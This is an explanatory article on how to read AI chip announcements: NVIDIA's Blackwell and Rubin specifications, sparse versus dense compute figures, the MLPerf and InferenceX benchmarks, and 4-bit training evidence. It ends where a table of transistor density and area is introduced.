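# Forecasting AI hardware progress from vendor announcements

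## What an AI chip announcement reports

Forecasting AI hardware progress from vendor announcements means using what a chip maker publishes about a new product to estimate how much computation it will deliver and when. The products are accelerators, chips that specialise in the matrix arithmetic behind modern AI. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first developed for video games. Google designs its own accelerator, the tensor processing unit (TPU). *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs as by far the most widely used chips for AI work. AMD is NVIDIA's main rival in selling GPUs.

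Vendors normally announce a chip months before anyone outside the company can run it. The announcement gives transistor counts, arithmetic rates that hold only in ideal conditions, and speedups over the previous product. Forecasters use these figures anyway because how quickly developers can train larger models depends partly on how quickly chips improve, and there is often no other evidence yet about the newest chips.

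### Training a model and serving it

Running a neural network means multiplying inputs through matrices of numbers, called weights. To train a language model, an accelerator takes a batch of text, computes the network's prediction for each next token (a word or part of a word), measures how far off each prediction was, and works back through the matrices to find whether to raise or lower each weight. It then adjusts the weights slightly and starts on the next batch. Training a large model takes trillions of tokens, so developers split the work across thousands of accelerators, and the chips have to exchange partial results at every step.

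Serving a trained model to users, called inference, has two phases. The chip first processes the prompt, and it can work on all the prompt's tokens at once, which keeps its arithmetic units busy. Then it generates the answer one token at a time, and for each new token it must fetch the relevant weights and a stored record of the conversation from memory. Each new token needs little arithmetic, so the units spend much of their time waiting for data. Operators use this idle time by generating answers for many users at once, which raises total output but slows each user's answer. The speed each user sees, in output tokens per second, is called interactivity.

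### The lines of a datasheet

A transistor is an electrical switch, and the transistor count covers the whole package sold as one GPU. For a long time each GPU had a single die, a piece of silicon that factory equipment limits to roughly 858 mm². NVIDIA's A100 was already close to that limit in 2020, at 826 mm² by NVIDIA's own figure. With its Blackwell generation in 2024, the company began joining two dies of about the maximum size into a package that software treats as one GPU. Some counts cover a whole rack, the cabinet that links many GPUs into one system. *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports that at the launch of Rubin, Blackwell's successor, NVIDIA advertised 336 billion transistors per GPU and 220 trillion per 72-GPU rack. The 72 GPUs account for only about 24 trillion of those, so the rest must be in the processors, switches,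 network chips and memory around them.

Vendors report compute in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where one operation is a multiplication or an addition. Today's chips reach petaFLOP/s (PFLOP/s), or 10^15 operations per second. Nearly all of this comes from tensor cores, circuits that multiply small matrices in a single instruction. The first generation multiplied two 4×4 matrices and added a third, which Del Sozzo and colleagues count as 64 multiply-and-add pairs per clock cycle. NVIDIA's V100 of 2017 had 640 tensor cores running at 1.53 GHz, so its peak was 640 × 64 × 2 × 1.53 billion, or about 125 trillion FLOP/s. Engineers can calculate this peak before the chip exists, but it assumes that every core does useful work on every cycle, which real workloads never achieve.

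The rate depends on the number format, meaning how many bits store each number. FP32 uses 32 bits, BF16 uses 16, FP8 uses eight and FP4 uses four. With fewer bits, the same silicon can do more operations and move less data to and from memory, but the numbers lose some precision. NVIDIA's 4-bit format, NVFP4, limits that loss by giving each block of 16 numbers a shared 8-bit scaling factor. This brings the storage to about 4.5 bits per number, which is why NVIDIA's technical description of the Blackwell Ultra GPU lists the memory saving over FP8 as about 1.8 times rather than two.

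Datasheets also differ in whether they count operations that the chip skips. Since 2020, NVIDIA's tensor cores have been able to skip zeros if at least two numbers in every group of four are zero. A sparse figure includes the skipped operations, while a dense figure does not. NVIDIA (2024) listed the H100's headline rates with sparsity and added a footnote that they are half as high without it. For Rubin, the company lists 50 PFLOP/s for "NVFP4 Inference" and 35 for "NVFP4 Training", and states only in footnotes that the first figure is sparse and the second dense.

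High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits in stacks beside the compute dies, and its capacity limits how much of a model one chip can hold. A weight in FP8 takes one byte, so a model with 300 billion weights needs 300 GB. NVIDIA advertises that a single B300, with 288 GB, can hold models with more than 300 billion weights, but this is true only at lower precision than FP8. In NVFP4, a model with 300 billion weights takes about 170 GB. Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that the chip can read from or write to its HBM, and it often determines how fast the chip can generate tokens.

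Chip-to-chip links matter when a model spans several GPUs. NVLink, NVIDIA's link within a system, carries 0.9 TB/s per GPU on the H100 and 1.8 TB/s on Blackwell, and NVIDIA now lists 3 TB/s on its Rubin rack page. Traffic that leaves the rack goes over a network at 0.45 TB/s per Rubin GPU, nearly seven times slower. NVIDIA adds both directions together in its NVLink figures, while SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, counts one direction, so its specification sheets list half the speed for the same link.

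The power specification gives the chip's maximum draw in watts, excluding cooling and networking. NVIDIA publishes no such figure on its Rubin specification pages. *MLPerf Inference v6.1*, a report by the German site Hardwareluxx, gives 2,300 W, up from 1,400 W for the previous chip. NVIDIA says a 100-megawatt site can hold 40,000 Rubin GPUs in its MaxLPS configuration, which leaves 2,500 W per GPU for the chip and everything that supports it. If the press figure is right, the chips in such a site probably run below their maximum power for much of the time. NVIDIA still counts the full 50 sparse PFLOP/s from every GPU in the site's total.

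### Five NVIDIA chips compared

The table sets out five successive NVIDIA products, with all compute figures dense, per GPU and in PFLOP/s.

| | A100 | H100 | B200 | B300 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture, year | Ampere, 2020 | Hopper, 2022 | Blackwell, 2024 | Blackwell Ultra, 2025 | Rubin, 2026 |
| Transistors (compute dies) | 54.2 billion (1) | 80 billion (1) | 208 billion (2) | 208 billion (2) | 336 billion (2) |
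| BF16 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4 |
| FP8 | none | 1.98 | 5 | 5 | 17.5 |
| NVFP4 | none | none | 10 | 15 | 35 |
| HBM capacity | 80 GB | 80 GB | 192 GB | 288 GB | 288 GB |
| HBM bandwidth | 2.0 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s |
| Maximum power | 400 W | 700 W | 1,200 W | 1,400 W | not published |

Every entry comes from a vendor document, though some require arithmetic. NVIDIA lists the A100's dense rate in its datasheet. The A100 has no FP8 mode, but it can perform 624 trillion 8-bit integer operations per second. The H100 entries are half the sparse rates in the datasheet NVIDIA supplied to resellers. For the B200 and B300, NVIDIA publishes totals for whole racks, the GB200 and GB300 NVL72, so the entries are those totals divided by 72, and by two again where the total is sparse.

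A chip can have more than one correct figure for the same specification. On the eight-GPU boards that NVIDIA sells for ordinary servers, the B200 delivers 9 PFLOP/s in NVFP4 instead of 10, and the B300 delivers 13.5 instead of 15. Each B200 in the GB200 rack has 186 GB of memory instead of the 192 GB maximum. NVIDIA announced a bandwidth of 22 TB/s for Rubin in January 2026 and later revised it to 19.2 TB/s, but its page for the eight-GPU boards still lists 22 TB/s.

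Researchers who track hardware across vendors also start from the vendors' documents. Epoch AI, a research institute, maintains a dataset of more than 180 accelerators and takes their computing performance from datasheets, so a trend line through that dataset shows the trend in advertised peak performance.

### Five kinds of number

The peak specification is the most reliable figure in an announcement but the least informative about speed in use. It follows from the design, and outsiders seldom dispute it once the chip ships. SemiAnalysis, for example, lists the same dense rates for the B200 as NVIDIA does. Before then, the figure is provisional. NVIDIA marks its board specifications for Rubin as preliminary, with all values "up to and subject to change". NVIDIA itself wrote in its January 2026 description of the Rubin platform that peak FLOP/s alone do not limit modern AI workloads, and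 that the real constraint is whether a system can sustain its efficiency across compute, memory and communication.

A vendor projection is a calculated speedup on a particular workload, and the largest claimed gains usually come from projections. NVIDIA claims on its rack page that Rubin trains mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token, with a quarter as many GPUs as Blackwell. The footnote labels this as projected performance for a model of 10 trillion parameters, trained on 100 trillion tokens in one month. NVIDIA chose the model, the deadline and the older system, and nobody outside the company can rerun the calculation.

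A vendor measurement comes from running a real workload on real hardware, but the company chose the settings and nobody has checked the result. Publicity can blur the difference between this and an audited result. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026), a post on NVIDIA's blog, reported that Rubin's first entry in MLPerf Endpoints, a new test of serving AI agents, showed more than ten times the throughput per watt of the previous generation. The Russian trade site ServerNews reported the same gain in *Платформа NVIDIA Vera Rubin обошла конкурентов во всех тестах MLPerf Training v6.1*, but added that the Rubin figures were preliminary and awaited confirmation from the benchmark's organiser. Until the organiser confirms it, the tenfold gain is a vendor measurement.

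An audited benchmark submission comes from a vendor or its customer but follows common rules, and rivals can inspect it. An independent measurement comes from a third party that runs the hardware itself. The leading examples for accelerators are MLPerf and InferenceX, respectively.

### MLPerf and InferenceX

MLPerf is a family of benchmarks from MLCommons, an industry consortium. It has separate suites for training and inference, each with numbered rounds that typically run twice a year. MLCommons (2026) released Training v6.0 on 16 June 2026. Training v6.1 followed on 16 November and included NVIDIA's first Rubin entry in the training suite (NVIDIA, 2026).

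The training suite measures the wall-clock time a system needs to train a specified model to a specified quality on a specified dataset. Training times vary from run to run, so entrants repeat each test, drop the fastest and slowest runs and average the rest. MLCommons estimates on its *MLPerf Training* page that the remaining noise is roughly ±2.5% for imaging tests and ±5% for the others, so a lead of a few percent means little. In the closed division, every entrant must train the same model as the reference version, so results are comparable. The open division allows other models. Entrants also declare whether customers can already buy or rent the system ("available"), will be able to by the next round ("preview"), or cannot because it is experimental or internal. Entrants review one another's submissions, including code, before publication. MLCommons sometimes modifies or invalidates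 results after publication and logs the changes.

This review covers the submitted times, not the ratios that companies calculate from them. CoreWeave, a cloud provider, trained the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 to the target in 17.65 minutes on 256 Rubin GPUs and announced that this was 2.7 times faster than its own Blackwell entry. It disclosed in a footnote that MLCommons has not verified the speedup. Tests that last only minutes also cannot capture the hardware failures and restarts of a run that lasts for months.

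Companies choose whether to enter MLPerf and which tests to run. In Training v6.1, only NVIDIA's platform had results on every benchmark. According to Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1* report, the largest entry with NVIDIA's GB300 systems used 10,240 accelerators, Google's used 8,192 TPUs, and the largest with AMD's chips used 128. According to the report, only one test in the round allowed a clean three-way comparison, with eight of each company's accelerators. A missing result may mean that a chip did badly or that nobody spent the engineering time, and an outsider cannot tell which.

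When a vendor cites MLPerf properly, anyone can look up the claim. NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* page, for example, lists the round, division and entry numbers behind the company's inference figures for Rubin.

InferenceX (formerly InferenceMAX) is a SemiAnalysis benchmark that covers only serving. According to its *About InferenceX* page, SemiAnalysis keeps the test scripts in a public repository, runs them on the actual accelerators and publishes the logs, so anyone with the same hardware can repeat a run. It reruns tests whenever a configuration changes, such as after a software release, while MLPerf results are not updated until the next round. SemiAnalysis argues that fixed benchmarks go stale quickly and that participants often submit software tailored to the test.

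Some InferenceX tests use prompts and answers of fixed length. A newer one, AgentX, replays the timing and structure of recorded coding-agent sessions, with long shared histories and pauses between turns. The results include throughput per chip and per megawatt, interactivity, and cost per million tokens, which depends on assumptions about ownership and rental prices. The hardware list includes NVIDIA chips from the A100 to Rubin, three AMD GPUs, Google's latest TPU and OpenAI's Jalapeño.

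InferenceX gives no direct evidence about training, and it tests only models with public weights, which may differ from what the leading companies serve. Its supporters include NVIDIA and AMD, and NVIDIA maintains AIPerf, the program that generates the AgentX load. Open code and logs make bias toward any company easier to spot, but they don't replace the scrutiny by competitors that MLPerf entries get.

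### From announcement to volume

The stage a product has reached determines which of these numbers exist. A chip usually goes from announcement to samples (the first working units for testing), then to first shipments and finally to sales in volume. Companies' own labels don't reliably show the stage. When NVIDIA announced Rubin on 5 January 2026, Wccftech reported that the chips were back from the factory and in NVIDIA's labs for testing. GamesBeat's *Nvidia unveils six next-gen Rubin chips for AI supercomputers* reported that chief executive Jensen Huang, in the keynote announcing Rubin, described the platform as in full production for a launch later in the year. NVIDIA's current product page describes Rubin both as "now in full production" and as ramping into full production.

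Shipment is easier to establish because it shows up in financial results. NVIDIA (2026) reported that it began shipping Rubin racks in the quarter ending 25 October 2026, that racks were running at several cloud providers, and that Oracle and Google had made Rubin systems generally available. Rubin's first MLPerf inference results came out in September and its first training results in November. For more than eight months after the launch, outsiders had little information beyond NVIDIA's own specifications and projections.

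Reaching high volume takes even longer. The Rubin platform brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of production shipments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). NVIDIA called this the fastest product ramp in its history, but it was less than a fifth of the company's data-centre revenue for the quarter. The figure also includes processors and network hardware as well as GPUs, so it does not convert directly into a number of accelerators.

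## Putting compute figures on a common basis

A chip's headline compute rate usually combines the lowest-precision number format with the most generous way of counting, and both have changed between product generations. Dividing one headline by another therefore mixes real improvement with changes in what the vendor counts. Five steps separate the two:

1. Match the number format. Compare BF16 with BF16 and FP8 with FP8, and keep a separate ratio for each.
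2. Use dense rates. Halving a sparse rate gives the dense one for NVIDIA's chips, except in 4-bit formats on the B300 and Rubin, where the dense rate is more than half the sparse one and has to come from the vendor's table.
3. Count packages, not dies.
4. Divide any total for a rack, pod or site by the number of packages in it.
5. Divide by power, using the same definition of power for both chips.

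### From Blackwell to Rubin

NVIDIA's BF16 and FP8 totals for its Blackwell and Rubin racks can't be compared directly, because the Blackwell totals are sparse and the Rubin totals are dense. Each rack has 72 GPUs. In BF16, NVIDIA lists 360 PFLOP/s for the Blackwell rack and 288 for the Rubin rack, which makes the newer rack look 20% slower. Blackwell's dense total is 180 PFLOP/s, or 2.5 per GPU, so Rubin's 4 PFLOP/s per GPU is a gain of 1.6 times. In FP8, the listed totals rise from 720 to 1,260 PFLOP/s per rack, an apparent gain of 1.75 times, but the gain in dense compute is 3.5 times.

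On a per-package basis, in PFLOP/s, the possible ratios are:

| Basis | B200 | Rubin | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16, dense | 2.5 | 4 | 1.6 |
| FP8, dense | 5 | 17.5 | 3.5 |
| NVFP4, dense | 10 | 35 | 3.5 |
| NVFP4, sparse | 20 | 50 | 2.5 |
| NVFP4, B200 dense and Rubin sparse | 10 | 50 | 5 |

NVIDIA advertises the fivefold gain in the last row. Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin*, point out that this figure counts skipped operations for Rubin but not for Blackwell. Using sparse rates for both chips gives a 2.5-fold gain, but that comparison isn't like for like either, because the two chips skip zeros in different ways.

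Chu and colleagues trace the dense 3.5-fold gain to three hardware changes. Rubin has 224 streaming multiprocessors, the blocks of processing units that make up a GPU, which is 1.4 times Blackwell's 160. Its clock runs 1.25 times as fast, at 2.38 GHz instead of 1.90, and the tensor cores in each block do twice as many FP4 operations per clock cycle. Multiplying these three factors gives 3.5. NVIDIA doubled the tensor cores' width only for FP8 and FP4, so BF16 gains only from the extra blocks and the faster clock. Those two factors would give a 1.75-fold gain, slightly more than the 1.6-fold gain in NVIDIA's specifications, so the chip may run at a lower clock in BF16.

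Rubin's gain also depends on which Blackwell chip it is compared with. The B300 reaches 15 PFLOP/s in dense NVFP4, so Rubin's gain over it in that format is only 2.3 times, which is the relevant ratio for a buyer choosing between the two. *Vera Rubin NVL72*, a practitioner's write-up that labels each number as a specification, an NVIDIA claim or a hypothesis, guesses that Rubin racks will run most existing workloads 1.5 to 2 times faster than B300 racks.

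### What the 50 PFLOP/s counts

On earlier chips, developers could reach the sparse rate only by pruning the model (setting half its weights to zero in a fixed pattern) and then retraining it. According to Chu and colleagues, few did, because forcing so many weights to zero reduced accuracy, and chip designers adjusted. NVIDIA raised the B300's dense FP4 rate by half and left its sparse rate unchanged. AMD dropped this kind of sparsity from the 8-, 6- and 4-bit block formats on its MI355X to save silicon.

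Rubin instead skips operations on activations, the intermediate results that the chip computes as data pass through the model. This needs no retraining, so developers are more likely to use it. Published accounts differ on whether the feature can damage accuracy. In February 2026, Chu and colleagues described an engine that removes only values that are already zero, which would leave accuracy intact and make the speedup depend on how many zeros the data contain. They added that many engineers doubted it would work well. In July, Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?*, described a harsher method, in which the chip keeps two of every four activations and sets the others to zero. In the attention step, where the model scores how relevant each earlier token is to the current one, this could discard half the scores.

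The July description is probably more accurate, since NVIDIA had by then released its first public software for Rubin. Ibarra and colleagues noted that NVIDIA had published no accuracy data for the feature and that CoreWeave's early Rubin tests did not seem to use it.

The figure of 50 PFLOP/s does not follow directly from either description. Skipping half of all operations would double the dense rate to 70 PFLOP/s. A rate of 50 would fit a workload in which about 60% of operations run at double speed and the rest run at the dense rate, but NVIDIA's specification table gives no such breakdown. Until someone publishes accuracy results with the feature on, 35 PFLOP/s is the safer figure for a forecast.

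### Compute per watt

Rubin also draws much more power than the B200's 1,200 W. Chu and colleagues report two default settings for Rubin, 1,800 W and 2,300 W, and operators can switch between them in software.

At 2,300 W, Rubin's peak BF16 efficiency is 1.74 TFLOP/s per watt (a TFLOP/s is a thousandth of a PFLOP/s), about 17% below the B200's 2.08. At 1,800 W it would be 2.22, 7% above the B200's, if Rubin still delivered its full 4 PFLOP/s. It probably delivers somewhat less at that setting. Chu and colleagues estimate that the 2,300 W setting adds 20% to the rack's power draw but well under 20% to its performance.

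Rubin compares better with Blackwell when the power for cooling, processors and networking is counted. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72* puts the B200's total at 1.87 kW per GPU, against 2.5 kW per Rubin GPU in NVIDIA's 100-megawatt site. BF16 compute per watt then rises by about 20%. This is likely to overstate the gain, since Rubin chips held to that power budget probably fall short of their peak rates. Rubin's BF16 compute per watt may therefore be slightly higher or slightly lower than Blackwell's. The gain is clear in FP8 and dense NVFP4, at 1.8 times for the 2,300 W setting and at most 2.3 times for the 1,800 W setting. When a site with a fixed power supply replaces its chips, its compute rises by these per-watt ratios, not by the per-chip ratios.

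### Dies, packages and pods

At its GTC conference in 2025, NVIDIA counted each compute die as a GPU and called Rubin's rack the NVL144. While that name was still in use, SemiAnalysis noted that the rack had 72 packages with two dies each. According to Chu and colleagues, NVIDIA went back to counting packages in late December 2025 and presented the same rack as the NVL72 in January. Anyone who divides the rack's 2,520 dense PFLOP/s by 144 gets 17.5 per GPU, half the correct NVFP4 rate and equal to the correct FP8 rate. The old name also made it look as if Rubin's rack held twice as many GPUs as Blackwell's NVL72, when both hold 72 packages of two dies.

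Google mixed number formats when it launched its Ironwood TPU in April 2025 and claimed that a pod of 9,216 chips had more than 24 times the compute of El Capitan, then the world's fastest supercomputer. The pod's 42.5 exaFLOP/s (an exaFLOP/s is 1,000 PFLOP/s) is a theoretical peak in 8-bit numbers. El Capitan's 1.7 exaFLOP/s is a measured score from solving a huge system of equations in 64-bit numbers, which take far more circuitry to multiply. El Capitan has about 44,000 AMD MI300A chips, which Epoch AI lists at 0.98 PFLOP/s each in 16-bit formats. Its 16-bit peak is therefore about 43 exaFLOP/s, roughly the same as the pod's 8-bit total.

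### How training works in 8 and 4 bits

The 3.5-fold gain from Blackwell to Rubin helps with training only if developers can train in FP8 or NVFP4 without making the model worse.

An FP4 number can take only eight magnitudes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. To represent other values, the chip groups numbers into blocks and gives each block a scale factor that maps its largest number to 6. If the largest number in a block is 0.3, the scale factor is 0.05, so a value of 0.12 becomes 2.4, rounds to 2 and comes back as 0.10. If the block also contains an outlier of 3.0, the scale factor rises to 0.5, and the 0.12 becomes 0.24 and rounds to zero. NVFP4 uses small blocks of 16 to limit how many numbers an outlier affects. MXFP4, an open-standard format that AMD uses, has blocks of 32 and restricts scale factors to powers of two, so it is less precise. Outliers cause the same problem in FP8, but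 less severely, because it has many more values to round to.

Developers use the low-precision format for only part of the work. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes NVIDIA's own method, in which the training software keeps a master copy of the weights in FP32 and adds each update to it. Most updates are too small to move a 4-bit number to its next value, so they would be lost without the master copy. The chip rounds the weights to 4 bits for the matrix multiplications and adds up the products in higher precision.

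NVIDIA's method also needs several other safeguards. Before the multiplication that computes the weight updates, the chip applies a random Hadamard transform to both inputs, which spreads each outlier over its neighbours and cancels out in the product. The chip also rounds gradients, which determine each update, at random. A scaled gradient of 0.1 is a fifth of the way from 0 to 0.5, so the chip rounds it up to 0.5 one time in five and down to 0 otherwise, which keeps the average correct. Ordinary rounding would turn every such gradient into zero. NVIDIA keeps about 15% of the layers, mostly at the end of the network, in higher precision because training diverged when every layer used FP4.

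These higher-precision layers can take up a disproportionate share of the time. Suppose they account for 15% of a model's operations and stay in BF16. At peak rates, a Rubin GPU does 85% of the work at 35 PFLOP/s and the rest at 4 PFLOP/s. The BF16 part takes 60% of the time, so the average is about 16 PFLOP/s. The B200 averages 6.9 PFLOP/s on the same mix, so Rubin's advantage is 2.3 times. If the sensitive layers can run in FP8 instead, the advantage returns to 3.5 times. NVIDIA's method allows either format for these layers, but it also leaves some of the attention arithmetic in BF16, so Rubin's advantage in real runs could be less than 2.3 times.

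### Does the model get worse?

There is good evidence that models can be trained in FP8. *To FP8 and Back Again* (2024) warned that a naive switch from BF16 makes training unstable, and that a faster format saves money only if the number of training steps stays about the same. Better methods have since fixed most of the instability. *Recipes for Pre-training LLMs with MXFP8* (2025) reports 8-bit runs that match BF16 for models with up to 8 billion parameters and datasets of up to 15 trillion tokens. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in FP8, and the translation company DeepL has moved its pretraining from BF16 to FP8.

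Evidence for 4-bit training is newer, and most of it comes from companies that sell the chips. In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*, NVIDIA trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens in NVFP4 and again in FP8. The NVFP4 model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, stayed within 1% of the FP8 model's for most of the run and ended slightly more than 1.5% higher. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the NVFP4 model scored 62.58% and the FP8 model 62.62%. The NVFP4 model's average coding score was 56.7, compared with 59.5 for the FP8 model, a difference NVIDIA suspects is noise in the tests.

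NVIDIA has since used the 4-bit format for much larger models, including the 120-billion-parameter *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) and the 550-billion-parameter *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). Ultra was trained on 20 trillion tokens. To estimate the effect of low precision on its loss, NVIDIA copied the model at three points in the run and trained each copy for another 74 billion tokens in BF16. The loss gap between the copies and the main run averaged less than 0.4%. This is weaker evidence than a second full run would give, since a model trained in BF16 from the start might have ended up better than a copy that switched late. The main run also became unstable at one point, but switching to BF16 did not fix it, so the 4-bit format was probably not the cause.

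*What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by NVIDIA, Red Hat and an Austrian research institute, compared several methods on models of 8 and 30 billion parameters. The best method ended with a loss less than 1.2% above BF16 on the smaller model and less than 0.81% above it on the larger. With every layer in NVFP4, the smaller model trained normally for about 300 billion tokens and then diverged. The ranking of the methods settled only well past 150 billion tokens, and weaker ones often looked better early on. A vendor's short demonstration of a new format is therefore poor evidence that a full training run will work.

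Models trained in MXFP4 need extra training to reach the same quality. In *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4* (2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues, all at AMD, trained a 20-billion-parameter model to the quality target of an MLPerf benchmark. This took 5% more steps than in BF16 with a correction that stops weights from switching back and forth between neighbouring 4-bit values, and 20% more without it. They simulated the format on an older chip, so they measured steps, not time. *Pretraining large language models with MXFP4 on Native FP4 Hardware* (2026) also found that replacing FP8 with MXFP4 can increase the number of tokens needed or destabilise training, mainly through the multiplication that computes weight updates.

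Extra training steps reduce the gain from switching formats. The B200's peak is four times as high in 4-bit formats as in BF16, but the gain falls to 3.8 times with 5% more steps and 3.3 times with 20% more.

### How quickly formats spread

Most developers take years to adopt a new numeric format, even one that works. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) identified the training format of 272 notable models. FP16 and BF16 each gained early users within two years, were used in half of new models by about the third year and became the default within five. Based on that pattern, Epoch AI expects FP8 to become standard around 2028, with 4-bit training possibly following later. NVIDIA has sold GPUs with FP8 since the H100 of 2022, so FP8 would become the default about six years after the hardware became available.

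This probably overstates the delay for the largest training runs. Epoch AI found that models trained early in a new format tended to have unusually high training compute, often around or above the 90th percentile for their year. It could not determine the format of many recent high-profile models, because their developers publish little about training. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* shows that NVIDIA was using NVFP4 within two years of Blackwell's first shipments, but NVIDIA had more reason than any other developer to adopt it early.

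### Which format to use

Dense FP8 is the best default for training runs by large developers today. The evidence on quality is strong, and developers outside NVIDIA use it. Dense FP8 and dense NVFP4 also give the same 3.5-fold increase from the B200 to Rubin, so a forecaster comparing those chips need not estimate how many developers train in 4 bits. The choice matters more for the increase from the B300 to Rubin, which is 2.3-fold in dense NVFP4 and 3.5-fold in dense FP8.

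Dense NVFP4 figures work for estimating inference, since developers can round a finished model to 4 bits without training it in 4 bits. NVIDIA, for example, releases 4-bit versions of its Nemotron models alongside BF16 ones. The figures also work for estimating training when the developer is known to train in NVFP4, as long as the estimate allows for the layers left in higher precision.

BF16 is best for long-run trends, since data-centre GPUs have offered 16-bit arithmetic for about a decade. It is also best for software that has not yet moved to lower-precision formats. BF16 figures give a cautious lower estimate of the compute a new chip will add. If a developer's format is unknown, a reasonable range for Rubin's peak training gain over the B200 is 1.6 to 3.5 times per chip. Sparse rates belong in an estimate only when someone has measured the gain from sparsity on a real workload.

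### Huang's law

People also disagree about how fast AI hardware is improving because they count different number formats. Huang's law, named after Jensen Huang, is the claim that GPU performance on AI work grows much faster than transistor counts, which have historically doubled about every two years (Moore's law). In 2023 NVIDIA's chief scientist, Bill Dally, said that single-chip inference performance had grown about 1,000 times over ten years. He credited a factor of 16 to simpler number formats, 12.5 to more powerful instructions, 2.5 to better manufacturing and 2 to sparsity.

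Del Sozzo and colleagues at MIT object that the law mixes formats from FP16 down to FP4, even though the smaller formats can do less, and that it covers only a few recent chips. They find that this nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress, and they consider it implausible that formats can keep shrinking. By Dally's own numbers, removing the factors for formats and sparsity reduces the 1,000-fold gain to about 31-fold, a doubling every two years instead of every year.

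NVIDIA's 4-bit training results are the strongest argument for counting format gains as real. If an NVFP4 run produces a model of the same quality in less time, the saving is as useful to a developer as one from better manufacturing. Format gains also depend on hardware design. NVIDIA doubled the width of Rubin's tensor cores for FP8 and FP4 but not for BF16 because, according to Chu and colleagues, it expects most training and inference to move away from BF16. If that happens, a trend measured only in BF16 will increasingly understate what new chips can do.

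Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different estimates. Format gains belong in an estimate of what a particular chip will deliver to a developer who uses the format, but not in a growth rate that a forecaster extends for another decade. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* separates the two sources of growth, attributing a 12-fold gain over the last ten years to hardware efficiency and a further 8-fold gain to lower-precision formats. Together they give a 96-fold gain, but repeating it over the next ten years would require another 8-fold gain from formats. If halving the bits doubles the speed, that would mean going from 4 bits per number to half a bit.

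## What a transistor count says about performance

If number formats cannot keep shrinking, future chips will need more arithmetic units or faster clocks. The transistor count gives a first indication of how many units a chip has room for. NVIDIA's count rose 16-fold, from 21 billion in the V100 (2017) to 336 billion in Rubin. Dense 16-bit compute rose 32-fold over the same period, so the increase in transistors accounts for four of the five doublings.

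### From transistors to FLOP/s

A chip's transistor count is its density (transistors per square millimetre) multiplied by its silicon area. Its peak FLOP/s is the number of arithmetic units multiplied by the operations each unit does per clock cycle and by the clock speed. The transistor count limits how many units fit on the chip, but performance also depends on the share of the chip given to arithmetic, the number of bits per operation, the clock speed and the power supply.

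NVIDIA's B200 has 208 billion transistors, and only a small share of them do BF16 arithmetic. *NVIDIA Blackwell Platform* (Tirumala and Wong, 2024) lists 4,096 BF16 multiply-and-add pairs per clock cycle for each of the chip's 160 streaming multiprocessors, or about 655,000 across the chip. That is about 317,000 transistors per pair, far more than a multiplier and an adder need. The other transistors make up caches, registers, scheduling circuits, links to memory and other chips, and units for other number formats.

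A designer can raise performance without adding transistors. The B300 has 208 billion transistors, the same as the B200, but its dense NVFP4 throughput is 50% higher. According to *NVIDIA GTC 2025* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025), NVIDIA achieved this by replacing many of the 64-bit units, which mainly serve scientific computing, with 4-bit and 6-bit ones. BF16 throughput did not change.

Some of the transistors in a count do nothing. A full H100 die has 144 multiprocessors, but NVIDIA (2022) lists only 132 for the product. The spares let NVIDIA sell dies with a few defects.

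A multiplier circuit combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other, so halving the number of bits cuts its size to roughly a quarter. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023) gives 7,700 square micrometres for a 32-bit floating-point multiplier and 1,640 for a 16-bit one, both in an old 45 nm process. Peak rates usually only double when the bits halve, because four times as many multipliers, each handling half the bits, would need twice as much data in every cycle.

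A faster clock speeds up every unit but uses more power. For decades, smaller transistors needed less voltage and current, so engineers could pack more of them into the same area without producing more heat, a pattern known as Dennard scaling. *Heeding Huang’s Law* (Merritt, 2023) describes how this pattern broke down as small, fast chips reached the limit of the heat they could tolerate. Adding transistors now generally increases power use, and the maximum power draw of NVIDIA's top chip has risen with every generation since the A100.

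### Why vendors join dies

Chip factories print circuits by shining light through a patterned mask, or reticle, onto a silicon wafer, one rectangle at a time. The largest rectangle measures 26 by 33 mm, which limits a die to 858 mm². NVIDIA's main data-centre dies have filled about 95% of that area since the V100. Tirumala and Wong explain that NVIDIA builds to the limit because moving data within a die is faster and takes less energy than moving it between dies.

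Once a die is that large, only higher density can add transistors to it. Blackwell uses nearly the same manufacturing process as the H100, and according to a magazine article on Readly (2024), NVIDIA moved to two dies because the density gain was small. NVIDIA had put two GPU dies on one board before, as in the K80, but they were connected by a relatively slow general-purpose link, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues. Blackwell's two dies exchange 10 TB/s, more than the package's memory bandwidth of 8 TB/s.

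Smaller dies usually have fewer defects, which is one reason to split a chip up, as AMD does with the eight compute dies in its MI300X. NVIDIA's dies are still as large as the equipment allows, so joining them adds area but doesn't reduce defects. With the extra area, a B200 uses twice as much silicon as an H100 and draws 1.7 times as much power.

Rubin again has two full-size compute dies, but NVIDIA moved the circuits that communicate with other chips onto smaller dies beside them. Patel and colleagues estimated in March 2025 that this might free 20 to 30% of the area for computing. At that time, NVIDIA planned to release a successor with four compute dies, Rubin Ultra, in 2027.

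### Density and area, step by step

The table splits the change in transistor count at each of four product steps into area and density, and compares them with the gain in dense 16-bit compute (FP16 for the V100, BF16 for the others).

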